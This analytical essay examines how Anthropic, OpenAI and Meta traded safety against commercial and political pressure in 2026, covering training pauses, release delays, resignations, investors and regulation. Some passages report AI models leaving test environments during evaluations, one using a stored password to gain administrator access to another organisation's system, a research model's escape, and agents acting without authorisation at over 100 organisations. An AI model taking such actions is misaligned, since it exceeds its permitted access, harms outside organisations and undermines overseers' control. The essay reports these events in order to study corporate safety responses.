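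Six weeks is more than a month, so Anthropic was probably describing the same delay both times, as Tech Trenches assumes. The November essay added the months, the possible extension, the staff transfers and another purpose, improving the model's alignment. Anthropic may have widened the project during those five weeks, or it may have stressed trade secrets to shareholders, who have an obvious interest in them, and alignment to the public, which has more reason to care how the model behaves.

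The prospectus is better evidence that the delay was real, because a company risks legal action if it makes false statements to investors. But it doesn't confirm the dates. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. As with the 14-day wait, evaluators inside the company could check the dates, in this case from the original training plan and the computing logs.

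Amodei said that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern that one had occurred. According to NDTV, Anthropic did disclose in its prospectus that four models had reached real computer systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. In response, Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

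Amodei's account is plausible for the security work, since protecting model weights from theft wouldn't stop a model from leaving a badly configured test. It is less convincing for the alignment work, because Anthropic had said in August that flaws in its models' alignment contributed to such incidents. The incidents may not have determined when the delay happened, but they probably influenced how Anthropic used the extra time.

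Both companies launched or continued to sell strong models around the time of each change.

| Change | Likely trigger | How long it lasted | Products around that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic moves 150 product engineers, from April | Its models' hacking skills | Most teams back by early summer | Fable 5, June 9 |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer | Hugging Face breach and tests of Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Astra, September 3 |
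| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A research model's escape | 11 days | New model rated Critical, late September |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Internal tests | Planned October release cancelled | Astra still on sale |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 9 |

Except for GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's hold on new releases, the companies mainly sacrificed progress on future models. This makes some sense for safety, because a finished model has been through more training and tests than an unfinished one. It also costs less in the short term, because delaying a finished product reduces sales at once, while delaying pretraining reduces them months later.

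### Incidents and test results

OpenAI's two pauses are the clearest evidence that incidents change priorities. The company acted soon after each breach, gave the breach as a reason, and worked on the controls that had failed. If it had only wanted to improve its image, it could have funded a research grant or set up an advisory board, which would have cost much less than stopping its training.

An incident at one company can also affect another. Amodei said he wrote his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because of the Hugging Face breach and because AI had begun to help build its successors, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to reputational damage, public backlash and regulation that hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway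 AI*. In the earlier model of a safety budget, a rival's failure can therefore raise L, the loss a developer expects from harm, even if the developer's own models haven't changed.

But many incidents don't have this effect. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, yet it has announced only two general training pauses. Some of these incidents were surely minor, but the small number of pauses suggests that a company stops valuable work only when an incident is severe, public or repeated.

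### Resignations and protest

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and left the AI industry. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him the next day. Amodei published his first essay on pacing three days later.

Coxon's resignation came before Amodei's essay, but it can't explain the essay's main commitment, which was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. METR had already started its investigation there on August 12, almost four weeks before Coxon left. His resignation may have affected when Amodei published and how people received the essay, and Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that it brought safety concerns into the mainstream.

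Recruits can also influence the companies they turn down. In his November essay, which thezvi quotes, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that the companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This account is self-serving, since it presents Anthropic as the company others copy. But the mechanism is credible because a few hundred researchers are so valuable that a company can't ignore why they choose a competitor.

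Resignations don't always lead a company to give safety more priority. When Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, the company dissolved their Superalignment team. Coxon resigned when his employer was preparing to sell shares and its chief executive already wanted to slow down. People who leave probably have more influence if the managers who remain agree with them, because someone still has to argue for staff and computing power for safety work.

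### Rivals and Meta's response

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it. thezvi considered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 clearly the best model on offer in the autumn, so Anthropic was in a better position to delay than a company that was behind. Google didn't slow down in the same way. It has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

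When OpenAI slowed its work in August, Anthropic made no comparable commitment for its internal research. It didn't plan to release its stronger internal model, but it continued to use advanced models itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought this would help Anthropic reach human-level AI first. Anthropic also admitted that it had become less confident in its risk assessment, because its best task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability. That was a reason for more caution, and OpenAI's slowdown meant Anthropic would lose less ground by being cautious, yet Anthropic didn't delay its next pretraining run until autumn.

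Companies more readily copy a rival's safety commitments when they have to give up little to do so. Soon after Amodei's September essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan, which also called for developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress. Admitting evaluators means giving up some privacy and staff time, but a company that accepts such limits could lose its lead.

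Meta's leaders saw the same news and took a different position. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta with OpenAI in August. On September 15, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. But according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security. Meta may therefore differ from OpenAI and Anthropic more in its public statements than in how it treats risky models.

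Meta's place in the AI race explains its position better than short-term revenue does. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a delay to its AI models should hurt it less than a similar delay would hurt Anthropic, which sells little besides AI. A slowdown for everyone tends to keep companies in their current order, which suits the leaders but not a company that wants to catch up. Zuckerberg may also consider the risks smaller. The length of the Muse delay and the repairs Meta made during it would be better evidence of its priorities than his remarks about the rest of the industry.

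Smaller companies distrust the leading developers for a similar reason. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules only rich developers can afford would let those developers write the law and keep newcomers out. Amodei's proposals could have this effect even if he is sincere, because a small developer close to the frontier would have to pay for the same tests and waiting periods with far less money.

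### Investors

Investors might punish delays. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced one, but this is only weak evidence that shareholders liked the news. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Investors had also known since October that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, so the price may already have reflected most of the cost.

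Anthropic's founders are well protected from shareholders. thezvi reports that they jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Anthropic also had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it didn't need to rush out a model to pay its bills. Investors could still influence the founders by affecting the value of the founders' own shares and the price at which the company can raise more money.

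Critics suspect that the warnings are advertising. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings have repeatedly come close to a product launch or financing event, though it concedes that it can't prove anyone planned this. Anthropic made a confidential share filing on June 1 and a public one on October 26, listed its shares on November 19, and released models on June 9, September 22 and November 9. About half of all days from June to November were within eleven days of at least one of these events, so such coincidences are to be expected.

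The advertising theory also doesn't explain OpenAI's pauses well. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to delay its own listing until 2027, so it wasn't about to sell shares to the public when it paused training. The pauses also drew attention to embarrassing security failures. The theory is more plausible for the timing and tone of Anthropic's November essay, because the company had already disclosed a risk to investors and then presented it in the essay as an example of responsible leadership.

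### Law and politics

Neither company appears to have cited a legal duty as the reason for a pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the US government that it would delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Laws and lawsuits had more influence on which dangers companies covered. OpenAI restored risk tiers for manipulation in a document about its regulatory obligations, and it introduced parental controls the same year a family sued it. The prospect of future laws may matter too, since Anthropic lists regulation after an incident among the risks to its business.

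Political pressure pushed companies both toward and away from caution. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic co-founder of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering. But Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders weren't faking their concern. Eight months later, the same administration considered Anthropic's models so dangerous that it made the company cut off foreign users. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the disputed capability normal for any model that writes secure code.

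The June order shows that a government can quickly restrict a company's most valuable product, even against the company's own assessment. It is unclear whether the restriction prevented much harm. If the security executives were right, attackers could have switched to a rival's model while defenders abroad lost a useful tool.

By September, Trump had rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto writes, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. But on September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

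The accord is voluntary, so it is unlikely to have much effect on companies that had already made stronger commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised 17 days earlier to admit outside evaluators. The accord could matter more for Meta if its auditor can examine unreleased models and report problems to the board. Amodei asked for more in November, including mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license.

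### Where the resources went

OpenAI spent most of the extra effort on its research environments, where the breaches had started, and on Astra's defences against misuse. Anthropic concentrated on securing its model weights and internal systems and on aligning its next model. Work in these areas could plausibly prevent a catastrophe, but they are also where another failure would embarrass the companies most or leak their most valuable property.

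Some of Anthropic's projects fit commercial motives better than others. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, the methods it uses to build models. A thief could use those methods to train a dangerous model, but Anthropic would first lose its competitive lead. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A breakdown would make that number more informative. If most of the issues affected weights and trade secrets, the company protected what it values most, but if many affected test environments or customers' data, there would be a stronger case that it allocates resources by risk.

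Anthropic could also publish how long it took to fix equally severe issues in a flagship model, a cheaper model and an internal tool. If it consistently fixed the flagship's issues faster, the flagship would be getting extra protection, unless the other issues were technically harder to fix.

OpenAI already has the material for a similar test, because it has had to identify more than 100 organisations affected by its agents. For each incident, it could give an independent evaluator the harm done, the number of staff who worked on it, the time until a fix, and whether journalists knew about it. If OpenAI allocated effort by risk, two incidents that were equally harmful, equally hard to fix and equally likely to recur should have received about equal effort. If the publicised one got far more, OpenAI was mainly protecting its reputation.

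The evaluator would also need OpenAI's risk estimates from before each incident, because a company that has just had a breach can always argue that the affected system was its most dangerous one. The earlier estimates would show whether anyone had warned about the unmonitored training runs and whether managers had refused the staff or computing power to monitor them.
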